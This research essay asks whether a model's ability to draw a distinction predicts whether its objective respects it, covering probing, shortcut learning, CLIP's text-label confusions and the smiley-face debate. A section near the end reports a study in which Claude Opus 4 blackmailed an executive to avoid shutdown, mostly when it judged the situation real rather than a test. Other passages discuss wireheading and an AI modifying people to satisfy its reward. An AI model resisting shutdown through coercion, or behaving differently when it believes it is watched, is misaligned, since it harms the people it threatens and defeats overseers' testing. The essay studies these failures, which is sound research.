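# Does a model's ability to draw a distinction predict whether its learned objective respects it?

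## What it means to draw a distinction and to respect it

The people who build a machine-learning system choose its training data and the score that training pushes up, but they do not specify what the finished system will select for. Researchers call this the system's learned objective, and the builders infer it afterwards from the system's choices. It can differ from what they wanted even when the system did well throughout training. Some systems can tell what the builders wanted from something that resembles it and still treat the two alike, so the mismatch is not always due to an inability that better perception and understanding would fix.

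CLIP models are a simple case. They learn from captioned pictures, and they label a new picture by finding the short text (such as "a photo of a banana") that matches it best. If someone writes the name of a different object across the picture, a CLIP model will often give the written name. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong names onto photographs of 100 kinds of object, and one model's accuracy fell from about 80% to 52%. But the network still contained information about the object. When the researchers switched off a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the image to another, accuracy rose to 72% on the altered photographs and barely changed on clean ones, with no retraining.

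Three claims about such a model are easy to confuse. A model *represents* a distinction if it carries internal information that separates the two sides. It *uses* the distinction, or relies on it, if its output changes when only that distinction changes. It *respects* the distinction if it uses it in the way the designers intended. CLIP represents both the written word and the pictured object. It uses the word, since changing only the writing can change the label. But it fails to respect the difference between being a banana and having "banana" written on it. The contrast between representing and using comes from research on language. *You can lead a horse to water* (Pavlick, 2020) drew it to reconcile studies that found rich grammatical information inside language models with others in which the same kind of model failed to use that information.

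### Testing for each

Researchers usually test whether a model represents something by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the model is processing. A linear probe multiplies the activations at one layer by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. Hufe and colleagues' probes identified the written word with more than 99% accuracy from the last layer of every CLIP model they tried. Instead of accuracy, many papers report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

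A flexible enough probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't draw the distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends controlling for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. We learn little about the model from a probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones.

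Showing that a model uses a distinction requires an intervention. The simplest is to give the model two inputs that differ only in the property at issue and compare the outputs. Activation patching does something similar inside the network, by copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark and the model used it. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model uses the information.

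Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. When two components can each do the job alone, disrupting one leaves the output unchanged, so if removing information has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Any result covers only the kinds of prompt the experimenter tried.

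Whether a model respects a distinction depends on what its designers wanted, so no intervention can establish respect by itself. The intended feature is the property the designers want the model to use. A proxy feature is a property that accompanies the intended feature in training, but not always elsewhere. Training data are ambiguous when the two features lead to the same answer on every example. They lead to different answers on a disambiguating example, and the model's behaviour on such examples is the test of respect. Disambiguating examples include the defaced photograph and a game level with the coin moved away from its usual place at the end, which shows whether an agent learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

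### Readable but unused

A successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe reads. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied one small network and found information that a probe could decode but the network did not use, as well as information that the network used but a probe could not decode. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called the CLS token, gathers information from the others, and after twelve layers the network computes its answer from the CLS token.

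Huang and Chang took pairs of images, for instance one with a square and a rectangle and one with the square alone, and copied tokens between the two runs. In the early layers, as one would expect, pasting in the rectangle's token changed the answer from one to two. In the middle layers they copied only the square's token, and the answer changed to the count of the image it came from, although both images contain the square. Probes recovered the count poorly from these middle-layer tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. Probes also passed 90% on the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the final layers. The general pattern was the same across twenty image pairs.

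The authors tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving information about the count out of the object tokens. They think this has stopped by the final layers, where the count can still be decoded perfectly from the object tokens but the model no longer uses it.

This study used one network on artificial images, and the network as a whole must have used the count, since it could count. So the study separates what a probe can read at one place in a network from what the network uses at that place. Experiments on language models point the same way. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B and broke its direction into many small features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features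 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number at random flipped 1%. Even a statistically significant probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the probe's direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe scored 0.632 at detecting when a model would flip its answer, well above chance, but removing its direction changed nothing. Of three such directions, each in a different model, only the one with the highest probe score (0.778) had an effect when removed, reducing flips by 4.8 percentage points.

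Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a reason in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They measured how strongly the outputs of four language models respond to small changes in the internal activations in every direction. The response was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of those available, and these directions varied with context. A probe can also use the remaining directions, to which the outputs respond less.

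Information can even reach a model's output scores without affecting its choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a small counterexample. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always picks A, even though the right answer can be read from B's score every time. The distinction affects the model's scores but not its choices, which are what count as evidence of an objective. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested gpt-oss-20B on recalling which item went with which name, and found a probe that recovered the right answer on 73% of the trials the model got wrong. By their own argument, that figure does not show where the model went wrong.

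### Two features that always agree

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how a readable feature can end up with almost no influence. Let the label z be +1 or −1, and let training supply two features that always agree with it, a proxy feature equal to 3z and an intended feature equal to z. Both are perfectly readable, since the sign of either one gives the label without error. A linear rule multiplies the proxy by a weight w₁ and the intended feature by a weight w₂ and adds the results. It fits the training data exactly whenever

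3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many rules satisfy this, including (0, 1), which ignores the proxy, and (1/3, 0), which ignores the intended feature. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the squared error. Starting from zero, it moves them in the fixed proportion 3 to 1 and stops at (0.3, 0.1), the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. When z is +1, the proxy contributes 0.9 to the output and the intended feature contributes 0.1. If the two features conflict, with the proxy at 3 and the intended feature at −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The output has the same sign as the proxy, even though the intended feature is no harder to read than before.

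The 9-to-1 split is the ratio of the squares of the two feature sizes, so making both features ten times larger leaves it unchanged. If only the intended feature grows, from z to 3z, the two features contribute equally to the output.

Next add one disambiguating example, (3, −1) with the label −1. The rule must now also satisfy

3w₁ − w₂ = −1,

and the only exact solution is (0, 1). The features are as readable as before; the data have settled what the ease of reading them had decided by default.

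Gradient descent takes time to reach that solution, though. Half the summed squared error on the two examples is 9w₁² + (w₂ − 1)², which has a curvature of 18 along the first weight and 2 along the second. Gradient descent reduces each weight's error at a rate proportional to the curvature along that weight, so it learns the second weight nine times more slowly than the first. From the old rule (0.3, 0.1), one step of size 0.05 leads to (0.03, 0.19), which removes nine tenths of the first weight's error but only one tenth of the second's. The updated rule already gets the conflicting case right, but narrowly, with an output of −0.10. After ten steps, the second weight has only reached 0.69.

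That calculation weights the conflicting and agreeing examples equally, which probably overstates how common conflicts are. If one training example in a hundred is a conflict, the model improves about 280 times more slowly in its slowest direction than in its fastest. Starting from zero, it first gets close to (0.3, 0.1), the rule it would have learned with no conflicts, and then moves slowly towards (0, 1). If training stopped early, the model would have seen disambiguating examples but hardly learned from them.

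Real networks are more complicated than the linear example, but they show similar effects. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks in which most of the training data cluster around a proxy. The error along each direction decays exponentially, and it decays faster along the directions belonging to the larger clusters. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly in the paper's experiments. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separately varies how reliably a feature indicates the label and how available the feature is, partly by changing its size, as in the example above. It then tests each trained network on a grid of 900 cases covering agreement and conflict between the features. Networks with nonlinear layers could rely more on the more available feature even when it was the less reliable one,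 and greater depth made this worse. Linear models stayed close to the best possible rule, probably because the training data in that experiment, unlike the ambiguous data above, included cases in which the features disagreed. If so, the linear example understates the problem, because a nonlinear network may rely on the easy feature even when its training data include evidence against it.

### What ability might predict

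A model that cannot represent a distinction cannot respect it, because its output cannot depend on which side of the distinction an input falls. The open question is whether, among models that can draw a distinction, those that draw it better are more likely to respect it.

The answer may depend on how one measures ability. One measure is whether a probe can read the distinction at all. This predicts nothing in the worked example, because a probe can read both features perfectly. A second measure is extractability, or how easily a feature can be learned from the model's representation, which researchers measure by the data and effort a probe needs. The intended feature's extractability matters relative to the proxy's. Some evidence suggests that graded measures like this carry information that a yes-or-no test misses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a score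 for how accessible a concept was inside a model tracked how far researchers could shift the output by adding that concept's direction to the activations, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. But adding a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally rely on that direction. A third measure is general capability, such as size or benchmark performance. If greater capability sharpens the intended feature and the proxy in equal proportion, the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect the model to change which one it follows.

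The evidence on these questions comes from three kinds of system. A classifier gives one answer per input, and experiments on it reveal its decision rule. A reward model has a scoring rule, which it learns from human or AI preferences. Engineers then use its scores to train another model, whose objective may differ from that rule. Only an agent, which takes a series of actions towards some end, has a goal in the ordinary sense, and findings about classifiers and reward models bear on agents' goals by analogy. The analogy can fail when a classifier is only one part of an agent. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) gave a simulated household robot a CLIP model to help it recognise objects, and misleading written labels in the rooms caused it to pick up and deliver the wrong things. The robot's classifier had the faulty rule described at the start, but its planner was still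 searching for the object the user had named.

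## Real humans and pictures of humans

The question of whether a model that can draw a distinction will learn an objective that respects it comes from a dispute about smiles, and is older than the networks on which researchers now test it. In a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very capable machines love people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as a source of reinforcement, so that human happiness would strengthen the behaviour that led to it and unhappiness would weaken it. Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws of conduct because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent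 lawyer looking for loopholes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that things other than happy people could trigger the same recogniser. His example in a May 2003 email exchange was a vast number of tiny mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter, it was a galaxy tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that a superintelligence's recogniser would be more accurate than any person and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls this "the majority lay opinion".

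### Hibbard's argument

Written out in steps, Hibbard's reply needs a premise that he did not state:

1. An AI that could fill the galaxy with anything would have to be superintelligent.
2. A superintelligent AI could tell a smiley face from a human face at least as well as people can.
3. (Unstated) An AI that can tell two things apart will not count one as the other when it decides what to pursue.
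4. So a superintelligent AI reinforced by human smiles would not fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell real humans from pictures of humans, which answers the charge of contradiction. He rejected the unstated premise that its learned objective would therefore respect the distinction. In an email, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that telling two pictures apart takes almost no intelligence, because a program can compare them pixel by pixel. Deciding which new pictures count as smiles is a different task. It depends on what the person who labelled the training pictures had in mind, and the new pictures don't contain that information.

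He returned to the dispute two years later in a blog post, *Magical Categories* (2008). Replying to a reader who doubted that a superintelligence would make such a mistake, he said that the issue was classification, not differentiation. A tiny smiley face differs from an ordinary human smile, but so does the smile of someone with half their face burned off. A superintelligence would notice that both are unusual, but it could not work out from that alone that its trainers would want it to count the burned person's smile and reject the smiley.

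Yudkowsky also used Hibbard's point against him. If a superintelligence never confuses smiling faces with happiness but is reinforced by smiling faces, it will keep pursuing them. Knowing the difference will only make it better at getting smiling faces without the happiness, so sharper discrimination makes the outcome worse in this case.

Hibbard defended the unstated premise in two ways, first by appealing to child development. Hibbard (2003) argued that babies love their mothers because of simple values such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that these grow into a rich set of values as the baby learns how the world works. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one such simple value for him, yet it never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected any truly intelligent AI to develop the same way. Babies do show that simple rewards can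 grow into something better, but they all belong to one species with its own evolved reward system, and that species also invented heroin, which stimulates the system directly.

Hibbard gave his better defence at the end of the 2006 exchange. He wrote that people constantly rely on agreeing with each other about what words cover, and that there is close to unanimous agreement that a molecular smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent mind, he argued, will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". This drops the claim that intelligence is enough, since intelligence only makes the AI better at learning what the reinforcement rewards. The defence therefore depends on training having already given the AI the objective of agreeing with people, rather than something that resembles agreement.

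### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's case against the proposal can be set out in the same way:

1. The labelled examples fit many different rules, and these rules disagree about cases unlike the examples.
2. Which rule the AI acquires depends on how its learning method generalises, and greater intelligence does not by itself bring that closer to what the trainers want.
3. The trainers will not label the decisive cases in time, because a weak AI cannot produce them and a superintelligent one is past correcting.
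4. An AI that pursues the learned rule with great power will make whatever satisfies the rule most cheaply.
5. So an AI that sees the difference perfectly well may still fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

*Magical Categories* supports the claim about many rules with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each image can fall on either side of the line between smiles and everything else, which gives

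2^(2^65,536)

possible rules. Each label eliminates only half of the rules still in play. A learner that relied on elimination alone would therefore need a label for every possible image. Its verdict on any image it has not seen comes from its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

The count is correct, but it applies equally to recognising cats, which networks learn to do well from a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. It proves only that a learner could acquire the wrong rule. To show that it probably will, Yudkowsky must also show that the learner's bias departs from what the trainers want on the cases that matter.

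Yudkowsky's illustration was a story, which he said might not be true, about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, then classified 100 more photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In the 2006 email Yudkowsky also reversed the story. Someone who wants a detector for cloudy days uses the same photographs with a slightly different learning method and gets a detector for tanks instead. He argued that even a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way given the same examples.

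That argument is convincing if the network learns only from the photographs. It is less convincing for a system that has also learned a great deal about tanks, armies and what people tend to want from a detector. Such a system is closer to what Hibbard meant by a superintelligence, and to today's large models. Wider learning could change the bias itself by making the intended rule easier to learn. Or it could provide good representations of both tanks and weather without much changing which one the system relies on. Yudkowsky gave no evidence about which happens, and hardly any existed in 2006.

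The two men also had different machines in mind. In the 2001 proposal, simple machines first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then install the finished recogniser in a more intelligent system. That system's intelligence does not affect what the recogniser accepts. The system may be able to distinguish a smiley face from a person and still get reinforcement for making smiley faces, much as the household robot described earlier could search for the right object while its CLIP model identified the wrong one. In his reply, Hibbard assumed instead that engineers able to build a superintelligence would also build a superb recogniser. The recogniser itself would then be highly capable, and the dispute over whether ability is enough would apply to it directly.

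### Adding the missing examples

Hibbard remarked in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can be trained to tell smiley faces from human faces. So he could have given a more practical answer, which is that the trainers could collect pictures of smiley faces, dolls, masks and statues and label them all "not a smile".

Yudkowsky (2006) had explained in an earlier email why he expected such labels to be missing. A young AI cannot tile the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody frowns at it for doing so. By the time it can, the trainers' frowns are outweighed by a vast number of molecular smiles. But this argument covers only the corrections people make in response to what the AI does. Trainers can photograph a doll without molecular technology and label the picture before the AI has done anything. In the worked example with two features, a single example on which the features conflicted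 was enough to change which rule fitted the data, so Hibbard's answer succeeds against the literal smiley face.

The trainers will still fail to think of some cases. *Magical Categories* argues that people underestimate how many there are, because they use their own values to settle each borderline case and hardly notice doing so. A passive classifier can tolerate some mistakes of this kind, but an AI that searches for the easiest thing to produce that its recogniser will accept cannot, because the search leads it to the mistakes.

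Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recogniser wrongly accepts one kind of object in a million, with the errors scattered at random. A test on 1,000 kinds of object would have a 99.9% chance of finding no errors. An AI that could consider ten million kinds would find about ten errors on average, and would have roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. If extra training examples cut the error rate to one in a billion, the same search would have only about a 1% chance of finding an error. Adding examples therefore helps, but the error rate has to fall faster than the AI's search widens.

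Hibbard had already changed his design so that the system would keep receiving labels. In a 2004 paper he proposed running two learning processes in parallel. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The other would learn how to act, reinforced by happiness as the first process defined it. By June 2006, he had repudiated the hard-wired version. Continued learning meets part of Yudkowsky's objection, since people could rule on strange new cases as they came up.

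Yudkowsky replied that this only moved the problem, because the AI must now distinguish a person who agrees from tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The AI can draw this distinction, but whether it counts the speakers as agreement still depends on the rule it learned. The same difficulty arises with any signal that stands in for people's approval. Later writers discussed it as the pointers problem, which is how to make an objective refer to the things people care about rather than to evidence of them.

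*Magical Categories* also raises a different objection, which applies even if the AI's concept of a smile covers exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile. This AI respects the distinction between a real face and a picture, and the harm comes from having chosen smiles as the target.

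Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this, writing in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that an AI of his design would increase its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face objection was wrong, and called it moot. The failure he conceded doesn't require the AI to misjudge who is human or who is satisfied, so a better recogniser would not prevent it.

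### Depiction in CLIP

The dispute left open how a trained system would generalise from people to pictures of people. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence from several CLIP models. The researchers looked for the pictures that most strongly activated individual neurons near the end of each model's image-processing half. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". Another responded to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Donald Trump. A third, which the researchers took to represent happiness, responded to smiles and to words like "joy".

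Inception v1, an image classifier older than CLIP, had a neuron that detected people's faces in photographs but did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text. By Hibbard's standard the older network did better, since its face neuron did not respond to drawn faces as it did to photographed ones, but it was less capable than CLIP. CLIP had learned more abstract categories, which let it recognise a subject in a sketch or a cartoon, and those categories covered pictures and names of a thing as well as the thing itself. In its summary of the work, OpenAI said that CLIP's neurons "generalize across the literal and the iconic" and called this a possible double-edged sword.

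CLIP could represent the difference between a drawing and a photograph, since some neurons in the same layer as the Spider-Man neuron responded to how an image had been drawn, rendered or photographed. The Spider-Man neuron nevertheless responded to photographs and drawings alike. This suited CLIP's designers, who wanted the model to match captions, because people caption a drawing of Spider-Man with his name. It would be a fault if another designer wanted to reward real happiness and used the happiness neuron as a source of reinforcement, because a sheet of paper with "joy" written on it could then earn a reward.

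Written labels are a clearer failure, because it is clear what the designers wanted. Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs and recorded how often a classifier built on CLIP switched to the category they were targeting. Before they added any text, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The word "trash" switched its answer to waste container on 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" switched it to great white shark on 62.2%, and a row of dollar signs switched it to piggy bank on 36.4%. The text changed only about 7 or 8% of the pixels. A photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" written across it got a probability of 83.7% for pizza and 1.5% for chihuahua.

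Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP represents written words and objects separately. They suspected the confusion came from the training pictures, where the writing on a product or sign usually names the thing it is attached to. Such pictures are ambiguous training data of the kind described earlier.

Two of their tests gave results that seem to conflict. In one, CLIP matched photographs of places to pictures of written place names, choosing the right name out of 365 in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 0.3% by chance. So the image encoder had linked words to the look of what they describe. But CLIP could also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of random letters, it found the matching string among 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. A nonsense string has no associated object,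 so reading had to be partly separate from recognising things.

To separate reading from object recognition, the researchers trained a linear projection, a matrix that keeps some directions of CLIP's 512-dimensional output and discards the rest. They trained it on photographs, pictures of words, and photographs with words printed on them, specifying which pairs it should bring together and which it should push apart. One version, which kept 64 dimensions, identified a real word printed on a photograph 90% of the time, up from 63% for unmodified CLIP, but its accuracy at naming the object in a clean photograph fell from 57% to 0.2%. Another version identified the printed word only 0.2% of the time, and its accuracy at naming the object beneath the word rose from 33% to about 41%.

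This is strong evidence that CLIP already represented the distinction, because a linear map cannot add information that the network's output lacks. It also gives some support to Hibbard's practical answer, since a modest amount of training on examples that separated the features made the model classify by the object more often. But the repair was partial. It recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the writing on altered photographs, and accuracy on clean ones fell from 57% to 50%. The researchers also knew in advance that writing was the problem, as Hufe and colleagues did when they switched off the attention heads responsible for it.

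More recent vision-language models join an image encoder like CLIP's to a large language model, so that a user can ask questions about a picture. *SCAM* (2025) tested such models on photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the labels could still mislead leading models, particularly those with a vulnerable image encoder. Models with a larger language component were less easily misled and also better at understanding the written text, so in this case the ability to draw the distinction and respect for it improved together. One likely reason is that a vision-language model can use a question such as "what object is this?" to determine which feature matters. CLIP only picks the caption that fits best, and "iPod" is not an absurd caption for an apple with "iPod" written on it.

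However, current models may not use information even when it is clearly visible. According to *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), vision-language models shown two legible layers of text read only one of them.

### A smile and a written word

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher and co-founder of Aligned AI, turned the smiley-face dispute into something others could measure. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described an AI whose reward depends on pictures of people. The smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". If the AI later becomes able to change the writing, it can collect its reward without making anyone smile. Armstrong called this a toy model of wireheading, in which a system takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

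Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a benchmark that contains pictures of this kind. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD". An unlabelled set also includes smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". A program must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that follows the expression and one that follows the word. Both classifiers are then tested on equal numbers of each of the four combinations of expression and word.

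The benchmark does not define either classifier as the right one, since the labelled data would be the same whether someone wanted to detect emotions or extract text from pictures. Yudkowsky made the same point about tanks and weather, but Aligned AI built a procedure around it, in which the program works out both rules, finds a picture on which they disagree, and asks a person how to label it. Once the program has narrowed the possibilities to two, one answer is enough to choose between them.

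In Aligned AI's results, its best method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicting ones. A program that learned only the word, and submitted that rule for both tasks, would get every word right and half the expressions, for an average of 0.75. The best method therefore separated the two features well without any label that told them apart. But it needed conflicting pictures in the unlabelled data and designers who already knew that it should look for exactly two rules, and a system that meets an unforeseen ambiguity has neither.

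Aligned AI said that an ordinary classifier might follow the word in HappyFaces images and ignore the smile, because the text is more prominent than the expression, but it did not report a measurement. The HappyFaces results concern a program's ability to find both rules. They do not show which rule a network would adopt if it were not required to find both, although they are sometimes taken to show that it would follow the word.

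### Real and staged situations

Language models face a related distinction when they have to judge whether a situation is real or a staged test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It could try to prevent the shutdown by threatening to reveal the affair.

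In one version of the experiment, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated.

These figures suggest that the model used the distinction, but they do not come from the kind of test described earlier, in which an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Every run was staged, and the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written. The runs in which it wrote "this is real" may have differed in other ways that also made blackmail more likely. For instance, the model may have been playing along with the story. What it wrote may also not match the internal information that guided its choice. A stronger test would change that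 information directly, or vary the evidence that the situation was real while keeping the incentive to blackmail the same.

If such a test confirmed the whole difference, the model would represent the distinction between real and staged situations and use it heavily, but its behaviour would still be the opposite of what its developers wanted. They wanted no blackmail in either case, and if they tolerated any, it would be in an acknowledged fiction, where a threat harms nobody. They would much prefer a model that could not tell tests from reality and never blackmailed anyone. A model that behaved badly only when it believed the stakes were real would look safer in testing as it got better at recognising tests.

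## Grammar and surface cues in language models

Researchers can control experiments on grammar much better than the blackmail experiment, because a program can generate thousands of sentences that have one property and lack another. They can check that a model is able to learn each property alone, train it on sentences in which the two always occur together, and then test which one it relies on when a sentence has only one of them. This is the most direct test, among the cases considered here, of whether a model's ability to draw a distinction predicts whether it uses that distinction.

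In the experiments, a language model first learns from a large body of text by predicting missing or upcoming words, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then fine-tune it on a small set of labelled examples of one task, such as sorting sentences into two classes. If a grammatical feature and a surface cue both fit the labels, which one the model relies on depends largely on its pretraining.

### Learning a feature and going by it

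In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained 12 of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the publicly available RoBERTa-base, which had learned from about 30 billion words.

Their tasks, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), combine four grammatical features with five surface features. The grammatical features are whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether the sentence contains an adjective, whether it contains an irregular past-tense verb, and whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than that of the similar-looking "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are whether the sentence contains "the", whether it begins with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence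 exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case. Pairing every grammatical feature with every surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks, and the grammatical feature counts as the intended one in each.

One task pairs the "-ing" feature with the presence of "the":

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
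| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

Both training sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so a model cannot learn the grammatical rule by spotting the ending. It has to find the main verb, which is "hating" in the first sentence and "hated" in the second. A rule based on the presence of "the" gives the same label as the grammatical rule on every training sentence and a different label on every test sentence. The test sentences follow different templates from the training sentences, so memorising sentence patterns does not help.

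The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical labels on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always goes by the grammar, −1 if it always goes by the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. For a model that goes by the grammar on a share *a* of the test sentences, and makes mistakes equally often on both labels, the score is

2*a* − 1.

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the model went by the grammar three times out of four.

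Warstadt and colleagues also ran nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which the training sentences were unambiguous. Most models scored close to the maximum on most features, but the models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective feature and the "eager" and "likely" feature. They left out ambiguous tasks involving any feature on which a model's control score fell below 0.7, so an inability to distinguish the features explains little of the remaining results.

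When no training examples distinguished the grammatical feature from the surface feature, only the 30-billion-word model consistently preferred grammatical features, and even it relied on surface features much of the time. The other twelve models mostly relied on surface features. Models could therefore learn most of the grammatical features after relatively little pretraining, but needed far more before they tended to use them when a surface feature would also work.

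Whether the models relied on grammar also depended on which surface feature was available. Most models ignored sentence length, even with no disambiguating examples. They relied heavily on title case and, to a lesser extent, on the presence and order of particular words. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar.

The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with disambiguating ones. The billion-word models switched to mostly following the grammar between 0.1% and 0.3%. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models switched between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never fully switched. RoBERTa-base had already partly switched without any disambiguating sentences.

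On this evidence, thirty well-chosen sentences changed a model pretrained on a billion words at least as much as another 29 billion words of pretraining did. The comparison may not be fair, because RoBERTa-base differs in more than the number of words. It is a single model that another team trained, and its pretraining text included news and web pages as well as the kinds of text used to train the other models, encyclopedia articles and books.

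Disambiguating sentences could also make a model stop using the surface feature without making it start using the grammatical one. In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base adopted the verb rule when only 0.1% of its training sentences were disambiguating, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so at 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule.

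### The same tasks with other models

If the amount of pretraining were decisive, much larger models should follow the grammar more consistently. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can be used to check this. The challenge was a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child typically hears by the age of 13. The organisers tested the entries on five of the MSGS control tasks and six of the ambiguous ones. For comparison, they tested RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

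Llama 2 averaged −0.24 on the six ambiguous tasks, so it followed the surface feature more often than the grammar. It was trained on thousands of times more text than ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, but both had a stronger preference for grammar. ELC-BERT, which *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) introduced, averaged 0.10 after pretraining on 100 million words. Contextualizer, whose developers made extra training samples by recombining passages from the same 100 million words, had the highest average, 0.24.

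RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37, which is hard to reconcile with the preference for grammar it showed in *Learning Which Features Matter*. The choice of tasks does not obviously explain the difference. The organisers left out sentence length, which most models had ignored, but also title case, which most models had strongly followed. They also used different fine-tuning settings, so the original preference may have depended partly on those settings.

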